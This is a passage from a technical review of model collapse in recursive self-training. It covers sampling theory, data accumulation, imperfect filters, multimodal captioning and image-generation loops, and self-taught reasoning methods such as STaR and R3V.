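Sampling also removes rare features altogether. A feature that appears in 1% of answers is missing from a set of 100 answers with probability $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. If the next model reproduces its training data exactly, the feature can never return. Suresh and colleagues show that a feature with $\lambda$ occurrences in the original data survives $k$ rounds with probability at least $1 - e^{-\lambda/k}$. For 50 rounds, this lower bound is 2% for a feature that occurs once, 18% for one that occurs ten times and 86% for one that occurs a hundred times. They conclude that forgetting is slow when there are many samples.

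Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, studied the probabilities of the next token after one fixed context. They measure concentration by $S$, the sum of the squared probabilities, which is the chance that two random draws give the same token. Its complement, $1 - S$, measures diversity and shrinks in expectation by exactly the factor from the Gaussian example:

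$$1 - S_k = \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{n}\right)^k (1 - S_0).$$

Eventually only one token remains. Each token's chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability, so a token that starts at 1% has a 99% chance of disappearing. The expected time until only one token remains is at least of order $n$ and at most of order $n^2$, and simulations suggest that it is close to $n$.

Here $n$ is the number of samples for one context, which can be far smaller than the whole training set. CUB-200 has about 30 training photographs per species. If the model gives one answer per photograph and each round's answers replace the previous round's, the expected diversity of remarks about a species would fall by about 13% in four rounds and 82% in fifty. This assumes that the model learns about each species separately, but in a real network, training on one species also affects the answers about similar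 ones.

Real networks also make errors that these examples leave out. Shumailov and colleagues list limited expressive power and imperfect training procedures alongside sampling error. They tested the combined effect by repeatedly fine-tuning OPT-125m, a small language model, on text from its predecessor. The model trained on real Wikipedia text had a perplexity of 34, where higher values mean worse prediction, and its successors scored 20 to 28 points worse. When 10% of the data in each round was original text, the decline was minor, although these models also trained for ten passes through the data instead of five. The experiment does not isolate sampling error, because the software searched for highly probable continuations instead of drawing them at random, which by itself favours common text.

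### What real and old data preserve

A fixed set of real data prevents total collapse. In the mixed version that Seddik and colleagues study, the model trains each round on the same $N$ real samples plus $n$ new synthetic ones. They derive an upper limit on how far the model can move from its first version, and infer from it that synthetic data should be exponentially scarcer than real data.

That condition is sufficient, but far from necessary. With a synthetic share of $\alpha = n/(N+n)$, each round multiplies the existing deviation from the first model by $\alpha$ and adds a sampling error. The squared deviation (summed over all tokens) therefore has an expected value of at most

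$$\frac{\alpha^2}{n(1-\alpha^2)} = \frac{n}{N(N+2n)} < \frac{1}{2N},$$

however much synthetic data the developer adds. Their own formula for $S$ agrees with this. With a large real dataset and far more synthetic data, it stays close to $S_0$.

Developers can also keep the old synthetic data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares replacing the data each round with accumulating it. The difference is easy to calculate for a curve whose variance is known, so that only the mean needs fitting. Under replacement, every fit adds a new error of the same size. Under accumulation, the $i$-th batch makes up only $1/i$ of the data, so its contribution to the squared error is $1/i^2$ as large as under replacement. A third option is to train only on the latest model's output, but generate as much of it as the accumulated set would contain. Each contribution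 is then $1/i$ as large. The table gives the expected squared error as a multiple of the error after the first fit, which uses real data.

| Number of fits | Replace | Replace with ever larger sets | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 50 | 50 | 4.5 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that the error in linear regression stays bounded when data is accumulated across rounds. Earlier work had shown that the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds when the data is replaced each time. They also trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. The test error rose when they replaced the data and stayed level or fell when they accumulated it. Replacing the data with ever larger synthetic sets still made the models worse, though more slowly, as in the table.

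Variety can be lost even when the error stays bounded. The regression model cannot represent this loss because its amount of noise is fixed. In the team's experiment with an image generator trained on faces, the error rose slowly even under accumulation, and the generator no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), citing Barzilai and Shamir, states that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain regularity conditions.

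Collapse depends more on where the data originally came from than on whether a model wrote it. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that train on each other's output. In this analysis, a model trained only on synthetic data avoids collapse if and only if all of its information comes from stable sources.

### The dispute over the word "collapse"

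Some of the disagreement in this literature is about definitions. Schaeffer and colleagues annotated 28 papers and found eight meanings of "model collapse". In some, it means that error on real data rises at all, rises catastrophically or grows without limit. Others refer to changes in the shape of the distribution, such as a loss of variance or of rare cases, or the appearance of content that the original data would never contain. In one, it means that additional data no longer improve the model as much as before.

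Two teams drew opposite conclusions from the same graph, which showed an image generator's error doubling by the fifth round and then levelling off. Alemohammad and colleagues, who had run the experiment, called this collapse because the error had increased. Gerstgrasser and colleagues took it as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped growing.

The same ambiguity affects *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob and colleagues, 2025). *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites it for the finding that even a small proportion of synthetic data can harm performance. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) reports that small proportions can "induce" collapse and that larger models tend to amplify it. These findings can be true even if the error is bounded. Suppose 1% of the data come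 from a source whose mean is off by one standard deviation. The fitted mean is then off by 0.01 standard deviations, however large the dataset. Up to about 10,000 samples, sampling error is larger than this. Beyond that, more data of the same kind bring little improvement, although the error never grows.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that several prominent collapse scenarios are easy to avoid, but that the threat to rare content is real. Their argument rests partly on the fact that companies pretraining large models on web data don't delete all the old data after each model. It applies less well to fine-tuning loops in which developers rebuild the training set every round, as Lin and colleagues did for their judges. However, those loops usually include a filter, which changes the mathematics.

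### Adding a filter that misses some errors

Suppose a filter keeps correct answers at rate $t$ and wrong ones at rate $f$. If a share $c$ of the answers is correct before filtering, the odds of a correct answer among those that pass are

$$\frac{c}{1-c} \times \frac{t}{f}.$$

If each new model reproduces the mix of answers it trains on, as in the birdsong example, each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $t/f$. With $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, a model that starts at 60% correct reaches 93% after one round and 99% after two.

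But a filter rarely catches all errors equally well. Label match, for example, catches only wrong names. Suppose 60% of the answers are correct, 30% contain errors the filter usually detects, and 10% contain errors it cannot detect. The filter keeps 90% of the correct answers, 10% of the detectable errors and 90% of the undetectable errors. The middle column of the table shows this case. In the right-hand column, the filter keeps 95% of the undetectable errors but only 85% of the correct answers. The table's figures are percentages of the model's answers, in the order correct / detectable error / undetectable error.

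| After round | Undetectable errors pass as often as correct answers | Undetectable errors pass more often |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 / 30.0 / 10.0 | 60.0 / 30.0 / 10.0 |
| 1 | 81.8 / 4.5 / 13.6 | 80.3 / 4.7 / 15.0 |
| 2 | 85.3 / 0.5 / 14.2 | 82.3 / 0.6 / 17.1 |
| 4 | 85.7 / 0.0 / 14.3 | 79.4 / 0.0 / 20.6 |
| 10 | 85.7 / 0.0 / 14.3 | 66.4 / 0.0 / 33.6 |
| 17 | 85.7 / 0.0 / 14.3 | 47.5 / 0.0 / 52.5 |

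In the middle column, the share of undetectable errors rises only because the share of detectable ones falls. There is always one undetectable error for every six correct answers. In the right-hand column, the ratio of undetectable errors to correct answers grows by a factor of $0.95/0.85$, or about 1.12, per round. The share of correct answers peaks after two rounds, and by round 17 the undetectable errors outnumber them.

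A false answer can easily score better than a true one, as the earlier albatross example showed. In that case, the right-hand column would look like success to anyone who tracked only the pass rate, which rises from 64% for the starting model to 86% after two rounds and 90% after seventeen. The pass rate can never fall in this mathematical model, because each round shifts the mix towards whatever passes more often.

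The arithmetic depends on the model reproducing its training mix. In real fine-tuning, the model may do so only partly, which slows every change in the table. It may also carry a false feature over from one species to similar ones, or learn a general rule that removes some undetectable errors. The pass rates may change as the answers change. The calculation also treats all questions alike, but a real filter lets more answers through for easy questions, which shifts the training data towards them. If the developer keeps only the highest-scoring of many answers, a slight advantage in score can matter much more than these pass rates suggest.

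Accumulating the data slows error amplification. Suppose each round adds a batch of filtered answers of the same size, and the model reproduces the mix of correct and wrong answers in the whole set. In the right-hand case, the ratio of undetectable errors to correct answers then grows by a factor of 1.26 in four rounds, compared with 1.56 when each batch replaces the last. The errors would need millions of rounds to outnumber the correct answers, because each new batch is a smaller share of the set.

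The undetectable errors die out if explanations that people have verified make up a large enough share $a$ of each round's training data. The condition is $(1-a) \times 0.95/0.85 \le 1$, so $a$ must be at least about 10.5%. At 5%, the errors would still end up in slightly more than half of the model's answers. The verified explanations must also cover the same subject as the errors. General questions about images, such as those in LLaVA-1.5's original training data, cannot correct a false claim about an albatross's wings.

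### What the theorems add

After many rounds of this kind, only the answers with the highest pass rate remain. Ferbach and colleagues (2024) proved a related result for training data made up of the outputs people prefer. As Yi and colleagues summarise it, the model's outputs converge to those with the highest reward, so the expected reward reaches its maximum while diversity collapses. The analysis treats the whole distribution of outputs and leaves out sampling error. This convergence is desirable only if the reward distinguishes true answers from false ones.

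*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) examines a yes-or-no classification problem in which the synthetic labels contain random, independent errors. According to Yi and colleagues' summary, there is a sharp threshold in this setting between complete failure and perfect accuracy. Random label errors are an easy case because they don't depend on the example's content. A multimodal model's errors can depend on content, as when it labels every dark seabird an albatross.

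A threshold also appears in *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), which covers a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. This method generates a group of answers to each question, raises the probability of those with above-average rewards and lowers that of the others. If $p$ is the share of wrong answers, its rate of change is

$$\frac{dp}{dt'} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2, \qquad J = t - f,$$

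where $t'$ is training time, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the rewards. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers die out, and a noisy checker only makes this slower. If $J$ is negative, they take over. The team added artificial errors to the rewards of a model with 3 billion parameters that was learning to write Python programs, and found the predicted change of direction at $J = 0$.

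This agrees with the filter arithmetic, since $t/f$ exceeds 1 exactly when $t - f$ is positive. But the equation uses one pass rate for all wrong answers, and that rate changes as the detectable errors disappear. In the right-hand column of the table, $J$ is 0.54 for the starting model, 0.10 after one round and −0.07 after two. Rad and colleagues note that the rates may shift during training and that the equation then describes only the current direction. A developer who tests a filter only on the starting model's answers could therefore find it very good and still end up with a model that makes many errors.

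In their analysis, GRPO also narrows the range of correct answers. Even if all correct answers earn the same reward, the one with the highest initial probability eventually displaces the rest. In the simple arithmetic above, filtered fine-tuning preserves the relative shares of correct answers with equal pass rates until sampling error changes them. Neither method can increase the probability of an answer that the model never produces.

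The purpose of the filter determines which answers count as errors. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive if the reward is meant to reflect valid reasoning. By that standard, label match could have a high $J$ as a filter for bird names but a $J$ near zero as a filter for explanations of those names.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested what happens to errors that a checker always accepts by training small programming models with GRPO on 250 tasks. One version was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing roughly a hundred additional ones. Over 400 training steps, the share of wrong programs that passed the original tests stayed flat in two model families and fell in a third. In the main experiment, the version trained with the original tests finished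 only 0.2 percentage points behind the other on new tasks. Nearly half of the accepted errors in that experiment were real bugs, and the rest came from faults in the test suites or remained unverified.

The flat shares are roughly what the middle column of the table predicts, because these errors earned the same reward as correct programs. An error's share could still grow if a checker favoured it. Zhang cites arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues (2026) in which systematic false positives led to anything from a plateau to collapse, depending more on the pattern of errors than on their overall rate. By contrast, Plesner and colleagues (2026) found little damage when up to 15% of verdicts were wrong at random, with new errors each time. Such errors tend to cancel out over training.

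The analysis by Yi and colleagues is the most useful for SelfSynthX because it includes a filter that makes consistent mistakes. Earlier theory often had no filter or assumed a perfect one. In their model, the developer wants to estimate the coefficients $\theta^\star$ of a linear regression. The filter uses its own coefficients, $\theta_c$, and accepts a synthetic data point if it lies close enough to the prediction from $\theta_c$. Each round generates data from the current estimate, filters them and fits a new estimate to the accepted points.

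In the first round, filtering reduces random error but introduces the filter's bias. The estimate improves if the reduction is larger than the bias. Over many rounds, the bias outweighs the reduction in random error. If the number of accepted samples grows without limit, the estimate converges to $\theta_c$, whether or not $\theta_c$ is the true value. A stricter filter makes the estimate converge faster, but to the same value.

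A made-up example shows how an early gain can reverse. Suppose the true value is 0, the value the filter favors is 0.3, the first estimate is −1, and each round removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 0.3. The estimate is almost correct after six rounds, at −0.04, but reaches 0.29 after twenty. A developer who stopped after six rounds would report a large improvement, and the filter's decisions would not show that continuing would eventually make the estimate worse.

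The theorem holds for a linear model with a carefully arranged set of inputs. It assumes that a single true set of coefficients exists, which Yi and colleagues acknowledge may not be the case for language. Their experiments with neural networks show the predicted early gains and plateaus. In one, an image generator started with 500 real pictures of handwritten digits, then trained for 40 rounds on the best tenth of its own output, as selected by a network trained on 60,000 real pictures. Its final error score was 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained directly on all 60,000. When the selecting network was weaker, the generator stopped improving early or began to get worse.

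Their language experiment resembles SelfSynthX more closely. A small model wrote news summaries, and the filter kept the eighth that shared the most words with human-written summaries. Test scores rose in the first of 15 rounds and then levelled off, while training without the filter brought no clear improvement. The filter's bias was presumably small because people wrote the reference summaries, but SelfSynthX's lists of chosen concepts are less reliable. If the theorem carries over, even loosely, more rounds would bring the explanations closer to those lists, and closer to the photographs only where the lists are right.

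## Ten rounds without a filter: image captioning and image generation

Few of the experiments behind this theory combine images and text. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025), in *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, ran ten rounds of self-training on a captioning model and an image generator. They used no filter, so everything a model produced went into its next round of training.

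### The set-up and its two controls

The captioning model was BLIP-2, a multimodal model from 2023. The image generator was Stable Diffusion, version 1.5 according to the main text but 1.4 according to the results tables. Both used 1,000 samples from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions.

In each round, BLIP-2 wrote new captions for the photographs, and Stable Diffusion drew a new picture for every human caption. Each model then trained on the resulting pairs, so every pair still contained either a real photograph or a human caption. Training adjusted all of the weights.

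Each round lasted 2,000 steps, with 16 examples per step for BLIP-2 and 8 for Stable Diffusion, or 32 and 16 passes through the data, compared with two per round in SelfSynthX. So much repetition can harm a model even if the data are good, so the two control runs are essential. One used the human captions and real photographs for training, and the other used only output from the original model, before any fine-tuning ("round zero"). The difference between this second control and the main run is the effect of recursion.

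| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | Overlap with human captions in sequences of up to four words, from 0 to 1 (higher is better) |
| CIDEr | Similar overlap, with more weight on words that few captions contain (higher is better) |
| CLIPScore | Similarity between CLIP's embeddings of a picture and a text (higher is better) |
| CLIP variance | How widely the embeddings of pictures or captions spread, a measure of variety |
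| FID | Distance between generated and real pictures in the average and spread of their visual features (lower is better) |
| Saturation | Average difference between a pixel's strongest and weakest colour channel (zero for grey) |

### Captions with more words and worse grammar

After ten rounds, BLIP-2 used about 200 more distinct tokens to describe the test images than the control trained on human captions, and about 100 more than the round-zero control. So about half of the extra vocabulary came from training on machine-written captions, and the other half from doing so recursively. The variance of the captions rose steadily, and perplexity rose sharply, which Hu and colleagues read as a sign that the model was spreading probability over more tokens. The captions also became less grammatical, and their BLEU-4 score fell further than in either control.

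This is the opposite of the shrinking vocabulary that earlier studies reported for text-only models. Hu and colleagues attribute their result to the pairing of captions with images. Photographs vary more than captions, so a model that learns to predict one from the other would raise the variety of the captions towards that of the photographs. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by repeating the run with a much more uniform set of photographs.

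Text-only models can also decline in this way. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, traced the fast loss of variety in their experiments to a detail of the sampling software. With a fixed random seed, the software reused the same random numbers for every request in every round. It therefore kept picking the same words, and training then made those words more probable. In one model with 1.6 billion parameters, the share of four-word sequences that were unique fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three rounds. When each request had its own seed, the share stayed at 0.999. Without the repeated numbers, five of the eight models drifted slowly. The other three became incoherent within three rounds although their word variety stayed high, much like BLIP-2.

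The contrast may therefore be due as much to sampling as to images. Hu and colleagues list both a temperature of 1.0, which allows random choices, and beam search, which looks for highly probable sentences, but don't explain how they combined them. A later review by Xie and Hu cites the experiment but describes captioning models in such loops as falling back on generic phrases, which doesn't fit the experiment's finding that vocabulary grew.

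### Alignment that rises while quality falls

The captions matched the photographs better at first. CLIPScore rose until round 3 and CIDEr until round 5, and each then slowly fell. In the round-zero control, alignment peaked after one round. For a while, both runs on synthetic captions scored above the human captions. Part of the later fall also appears in the control with human captions, so Hu and colleagues attribute it to both overfitting and the changing vocabulary.

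CLIPScore can improve while the sentences get worse because CLIP is sensitive mainly to objects and their properties, and hardly to grammar. A caption such as "cat grey on hood car sitting sunny" could score well. A developer monitoring this loop with CLIPScore would have seen three rounds of apparent progress. Using CLIPScore as the filter would probably have made the captions even worse, by favouring those that mention many objects over those that read well.

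A low BLEU-4 score partly reflects caption style. BLIP-2's original captions are much longer than those in MSCOCO, so a large gap to the human-caption control opened in the first round, before any recursion. The round-zero control is a fairer comparison because it starts from the same long captions. It finished at 0.039, while the recursive run finished at 0.017.

Newer models also seem to benefit from one round of training on their own captions. *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned eleven variants of SmolVLM, a model with 2 billion parameters, with self-written captions for between 0% and 100% of the samples. Variants with more captions generally handled degraded inputs better. An 8-billion-parameter LLaVA model got worse at TextVQA, a test of reading text in pictures, but better at the mathematical problems of MathVista. Because the models went through only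 one pass of self-captioning, these results are comparable only with the early part of BLIP-2's curve.

### Plainer pictures in stronger colours

The image generator's CLIPScore rose throughout, but its pictures became less varied, and their CLIP variance dropped four times as fast as in the control with real photographs. Objects and fine details that the captions did not mention disappeared, including much of the background behind a cat on a vehicle. The pictures fit their captions better because they contained little beyond what the captions described.

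Hu and colleagues also found that the average picture moved away from the average caption in CLIP's embedding space, although the individual pairs became more similar. Both can happen at once. For picture embeddings $x$ and caption embeddings $y$ of length 1,

$$2 - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\cos(x,y)] = \lVert \mathbb{E}[x] - \mathbb{E}[y] \rVert^2 + V,$$

where $V$ is the total variance of the differences $x-y$. Suppose the squared distance between the averages grows from 0.60 to 0.70 while $V$ shrinks from 0.80 to 0.66. The average similarity then rises from 0.30 to 0.32. With a growing distance, CLIPScore can rise only if $V$ falls by more than the distance term grows, and a loss of variety among the pictures can bring that about.

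Saturation increased in all three runs, starting in the first round, and most strongly in the recursive one. The likeliest cause is a setting called the guidance scale. Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it step by step. At each step, it makes one prediction with the caption, $c$, and one without it, $u$, and combines them as

$$u + s\,(c - u).$$

With a guidance scale $s$ of 7, the default in this experiment, the software multiplies every change the caption makes by seven. *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency* (Song and Lai, 2025) describes oversaturation as a common result of high scales and works on the problem in versions up to Stable Diffusion 3.5. In a self-training loop, the model learns from exaggerated pictures and then exaggerates again when it generates new ones.

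In *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on its own pictures for six rounds, starting from the original weights each time. At a guidance scale of 7.5, colours became saturated and repetitive patterns appeared. At 1.0, the pictures blurred until they had no structure left. The least damaging scale was about 2.5 for Pokémon drawings and 1.5 for photographs.

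Their mathematical model treats guidance as a form of selective breeding. Let $\mu_t$ be the average amount of fine detail in round $t$, $\mu'_t$ the average among the pictures that "reproduce", and $h^2$ the share of the variation that the next round inherits. Then

$$\mu_{t+1} = \mu_t + h^2(\mu'_t - \mu_t).$$

Yoon and colleagues model a guidance scale of 7.5 as using only the top 5% of pictures to produce the next round. In their model, the spread settles at a constant value, but the average keeps rising by about 0.28 standard deviations per round. Unlike sampling error, guidance always pushes the average in the same direction. So even without a filter, the way a model generates its data can act as selection.

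Older data protect less against this push than against sampling error. Even with 90% real images in every round, FID roughly doubled over the six rounds. Quality also declined when the team accumulated the data and when they used the larger Stable Diffusion XL. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' finding that accumulation keeps errors bounded may still hold, since six rounds are too few to show whether the decline would level off.

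The two teams disagree about whether good early results predict stability. Hu and colleagues found that the settings with the best FID in round zero also held up best after ten rounds. Yoon and colleagues found that a higher guidance scale improved the first round, up to a point, but sped up the decline. The teams used different pictures and a different image network to calculate FID, so the conflict may be smaller than it looks. Hu and colleagues also found that using more than 50 noise-removal steps made no difference to FID in round zero but led to better pictures by round ten.

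### The shift in depicted gender

Hu and colleagues had the generator draw 100 pictures of people in each of ten occupations, with prompts that did not mention gender. A classifier then labelled each person as male or female. After ten rounds, the share labelled female had generally increased, even in occupations where it was already high. The training captions contained no gendered words. If the model had only amplified its existing bias, it would have drawn even more men in male-dominated occupations, so the team looked for a cause that would shift the results only toward women.

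They suspected that rising saturation was increasing the share of women, on the theory that the model associates strong colours with women. To test this, they lowered the saturation of the generated pictures after every round. In most of the occupations, the gender shares then moved back towards those of round zero. Because the team changed the saturation directly, this is better evidence than the fact that saturation and the share of women rose together.

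It is unclear whether the people in the pictures changed or only the labels the classifier gave them. The classifier might, for instance, be more likely to label someone a woman if their lips and cheeks are redder. Reducing the saturation of the finished round-ten pictures and classifying them again would help to show which explanation is right. With 100 pictures per occupation, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points in either direction, so small shifts in single occupations could easily be due to chance.

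Similar drift can occur without any training. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) passed content back and forth between an image generator and a captioning model, keeping both models' weights fixed. The people in the pictures tended to become younger and, mainly when the topic was an emotion, more female-presenting. The mechanism must differ from the one in Hu and colleagues' basic loop, where the captions never changed.

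In some occupations, a shift towards women could bring the pictures closer to US workforce statistics. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared 8,000 pictures from four versions of Stable Diffusion with those statistics and found that the models under-represented women by 20 to 46 percentage points on average. The shift would still be drift, because nothing in the loop steers the pictures towards the statistics.

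### A second model, frozen or in training

Hu and colleagues then added a second model to the loop. BLIP-2 captioned the pictures that Stable Diffusion generated, and these captions replaced the human ones in the training data. When the captioning model was the one being trained, Stable Diffusion generated new pictures to match its new captions. The second model stayed frozen in the version called relabelling, while in joint training it was fine-tuned on the synthetic pairs before relabelling them. Further runs mixed in data from other frozen models or from two different sampling settings. The table shows the results after round ten.

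| Training | FID of pictures | BLEU-4 of captions |
|---|---|---|
| One model, on its own output | 253.2 ± 5.4 | 0.017 ± 0.012 |
| Control on round-zero output | 242.1 ± 5.8 | 0.039 ± 0.0012 |
| Relabelling by a frozen second model | 223.1 ± 8.2 | 0.032 ± 0.018 |
| Joint training of both models | 312.5 | 0.009 |
| Two sampling settings | 241.3 ± 6.2 | 0.024 ± 0.014 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 | 207.3 ± 7.5 | – |
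| With a newer frozen model (Flux.1 or MiniCPM) | 194.2 | 0.071 |

The first two rows show that recursion added only 11 points, or about 5%, to the final FID compared with the control that never trained on anything later than round zero. These FIDs are hard to compare with those in other papers because Hu and colleagues evaluated the pictures in groups of 200, while FID usually compares 2,048 features per picture. Small groups inflate the value, although comparisons between groups of equal size are still useful.

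The clearest result is the difference of 89 points between relabelling and joint training. Both use only synthetic captions and pictures, so the comparison isolates the effect of freezing the second model. The comparison between joint training and a single model is less controlled, because the single model still trains on pairs that are half real. The evidence for captions is much weaker, because the margins for the single model and relabelling overlap and joint training has no margin. The margins also seem to reflect different groups of test images rather than repeated training runs.

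Relabelling probably helps because it repairs mismatched pairs. If the generator fails to draw the vehicle under the cat, the human caption still mentions a vehicle, and the model learns a false connection. A new caption describes what the picture shows. Hu and colleagues similarly explain that, with a fresh caption, the model doesn't have to connect an old caption with ever-changing pictures.

Putting a tag in front of the original captions also lowered the FID, to 244.5 with "Synthetic image of", 245.2 with a bare "#" and 238.9 with "A bright image of". The tag's meaning evidently mattered little. Relabelling lowered the FID by 30 points, two to four times as much as the tags did, which suggests that most of the improvement comes from the accurate description.

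A frozen captioner constrains the content less than SelfSynthX's fixed concepts do, because its captions still depend on the generator's pictures. If the generator stops drawing glasses, the captions stop mentioning them, and the pairs still match. Dogan and colleagues observed drift between two frozen models, which shows that freezing the captioner does not by itself keep the content stable.

Hu and colleagues attribute the gains from mixing to the diversity of the models. This seems doubtful, at least for the two Stable Diffusion versions, which share an architecture. The additional models were frozen, and Flux.1 and MiniCPM are also newer, so they may have supplied better data. It would also matter whether they produced new examples in every round, which is unclear from the description. Combining generators can still have advantages, however. *PolyGen* (2026) trains models that link images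 and text on pictures from several generators, because older ones such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 produce more varied pictures, while newer, distilled ones produce more faithful but more uniform pictures.

### Newer models and added filters

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a direct repetition of the ten-round experiment on newer models. The closest evidence comes from models that both interpret and generate images. In *UniCorn* (2026), training such a model only on image-generation examples it had produced itself cut its score on MME-P, a test of visual perception, from 1,685 to 311. Its ability to follow basic instructions for pictures held up, so a developer who tested only the pictures might have missed the damage. Adding self-generated examples of captioning, judging and correcting pictures stabilised the model.

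Joint training can also succeed. *Mutually Adversarial Self-Training with Evolving Data for Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) trains the two halves of Janus-Pro-1B, one that interprets images and one that generates them, against each other. Each half trains on outputs on which the other failed, and the software rebuilds this pool in every pass through the data. The model improved at generation and, on average, at interpretation. Allowing only selected outputs into the pool may be the crucial difference from the joint training of BLIP-2 and Stable Diffusion.

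Models can still get worse when the outputs they train on are selected. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) describes training four families of programming models on their own output for five rounds, using various reviews to choose which programs to keep. All of them scored lower on two standard tests than they had before training, whether an outside check or the model itself did the reviewing. The choice of review affected only how far the scores fell, and no single policy was best for every model.

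## Keeping only reasoning that ends in the right answer

Most experiments on self-taught reasoning check only whether the final answer matches the label, which is much simpler than a code review. The model writes out its steps before answering, and if the answer matches, the whole text enters the training data. Unlike the features in SelfSynthX's bird answers, the steps can affect the answer, so a model that learns to write better steps may also answer better.

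The method comes from text models. In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues published STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), in which a model sees a few worked examples of reasoning and then attempts every question in a training set. The developer fine-tunes the original model on the texts that reach the correct answer, and the improved model attempts the questions again. *Through the Lens of Contrast* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a further step for questions the model got wrong, in which the model receives the correct answer as a hint and writes a new text that leads to it. STaR takes one text per question in each round, while a later variant, ReST-EM, samples several and keeps every one that reaches the correct answer.

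### How a misreading gets through

Suppose a bar chart shows that a kiosk sold 34 ice creams on Monday and 48 on Tuesday. The question is how many more it sold on Tuesday, and the known answer is 14. The model writes two texts:

1. "Monday's bar reaches 36 and Tuesday's reaches 50. The difference is 14."
2. "Monday's bar reaches 34 and Tuesday's reaches 48. The difference is 12."

The filter keeps the first text, in which two misreadings cancel out, and discards the second, in which the chart values are correct but the subtraction is wrong. Fine-tuning then makes the misread values "36" and "50" more probable for this chart. If the model tends to read bars two units too high, the errors cancel in every question about a difference, and the filter keeps the flawed reasoning. The filter would reject the same misreading in a question about the height of a single bar, so its reliability depends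 partly on the mix of questions.

Multiple-choice questions also let in plain guesses. With $k$ options, a random guess passes with probability $1/k$. Suppose the model reasons its way to the right answer on some questions and guesses on the rest. If its overall accuracy is $A$, the share of lucky guesses among the passing texts is

$$L = \frac{1-A}{(k-1)\,A}.$$

If a model either reasons correctly or guesses at random, an accuracy of 60% on four-option questions means that it reasons correctly on 46.7% of them and guesses on the other 53.3%. A quarter of the guesses are right, so correct guesses make up 13.3% of all texts and 22% of those that pass the filter. With two options and the same accuracy, 67% of the passing texts would be guesses.

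Sampling more answers per question can make this worse. A model that guesses among four options ten times has a 94% chance of being right at least once, so nearly every question it can only guess at will produce a passing text. If the developer keeps one passing text per question, lucky guesses make up 52% of the training data. If the developer keeps every passing text, their share stays at 22%, because each question the model really solves contributes ten texts, while each guessed question contributes only 2.5 on average.

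Real mistakes are rarely pure guesses, so checking explanations by hand is more informative. In *Vision-Language Models Can Self-Improve Reasoning via Reflection*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2024) rated the reasoning in 100 explanations with correct answers from each task as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The share rated fully correct ranged from 8% to 70% across the multimodal tasks. Text-only logic and mathematics problems produced far fewer faulty explanations. The team attributes the difference to the models' weak recognition, for example of numbers printed in a chart.

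### Learning from failed attempts

Plain answer matching throws the failed texts away. Cheng and colleagues put them to use in a method called R3V, which they tested mainly on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL, another open multimodal model. Both reasoned so poorly at first that asking them to think step by step slightly lowered their average accuracy. The team therefore began by fine-tuning them on a small set of reasoning texts written by GPT-4o. After that, the models wrote three texts per question in each of four or five rounds and trained on three tasks:

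- writing a text that passed the filter, as in STaR
- turning a failed text into one that passed
- naming the correct answer after reading three candidate texts, at least one of them right

The six datasets cover tables, charts, geometry, web navigation, arrangements of simple shapes and mixed science questions. Qwen-VL averaged 48.5% after training on GPT-4o's texts, 59.3% with STaR and 64.4% with R3V. LLaVA-1.5 averaged 45.2%, 55.8% and 59.0%. Five of the datasets also allow training on bare answers, without any reasoning. On those five, Qwen-VL reached 52.0% with bare answers and LLaVA-1.5 reached 49.0%, compared with 60.7% and 54.8% with R3V. The reasoning texts therefore seem to help despite their errors. The advantage was smaller with STaR, and both models did better with bare answers on the simple shapes.

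Sampling over several rounds also helped. When the team sampled the same number of texts from Qwen-VL in a single pass, R3V's average fell from 64.4% to 60.6%. They ended the rounds when accuracy stopped improving. R3V improved on STaR most in the first round.

Adding preference optimisation (DPO) to STaR, by contrast, hardly helped, raising LLaVA-1.5's average from 55.8% to 55.9%. Cheng and colleagues think the preferred texts were too often faulty. In the kiosk question, for example, DPO would train the model to prefer the text with wrong readings of both bars to the one with correct readings.

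They argue that R3V avoids this problem, but that is only partly true. In the third task, the model learns to produce just the answer, so it has no faulty text to imitate. In the other two, it still learns to write texts that passed the filter, including ones with misread bars. The results for the trained models are accuracy scores, which don't show whether the reasoning also became more truthful.

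R3V can also improve a model without GPT-4o's texts. Trained this way, Qwen2-VL, a newer model, improved from 17.1% to 51.7% on the geometry questions. It reached 58.0% when it wrote three solutions to each test question and then chose among them.

### Comparing similar pictures

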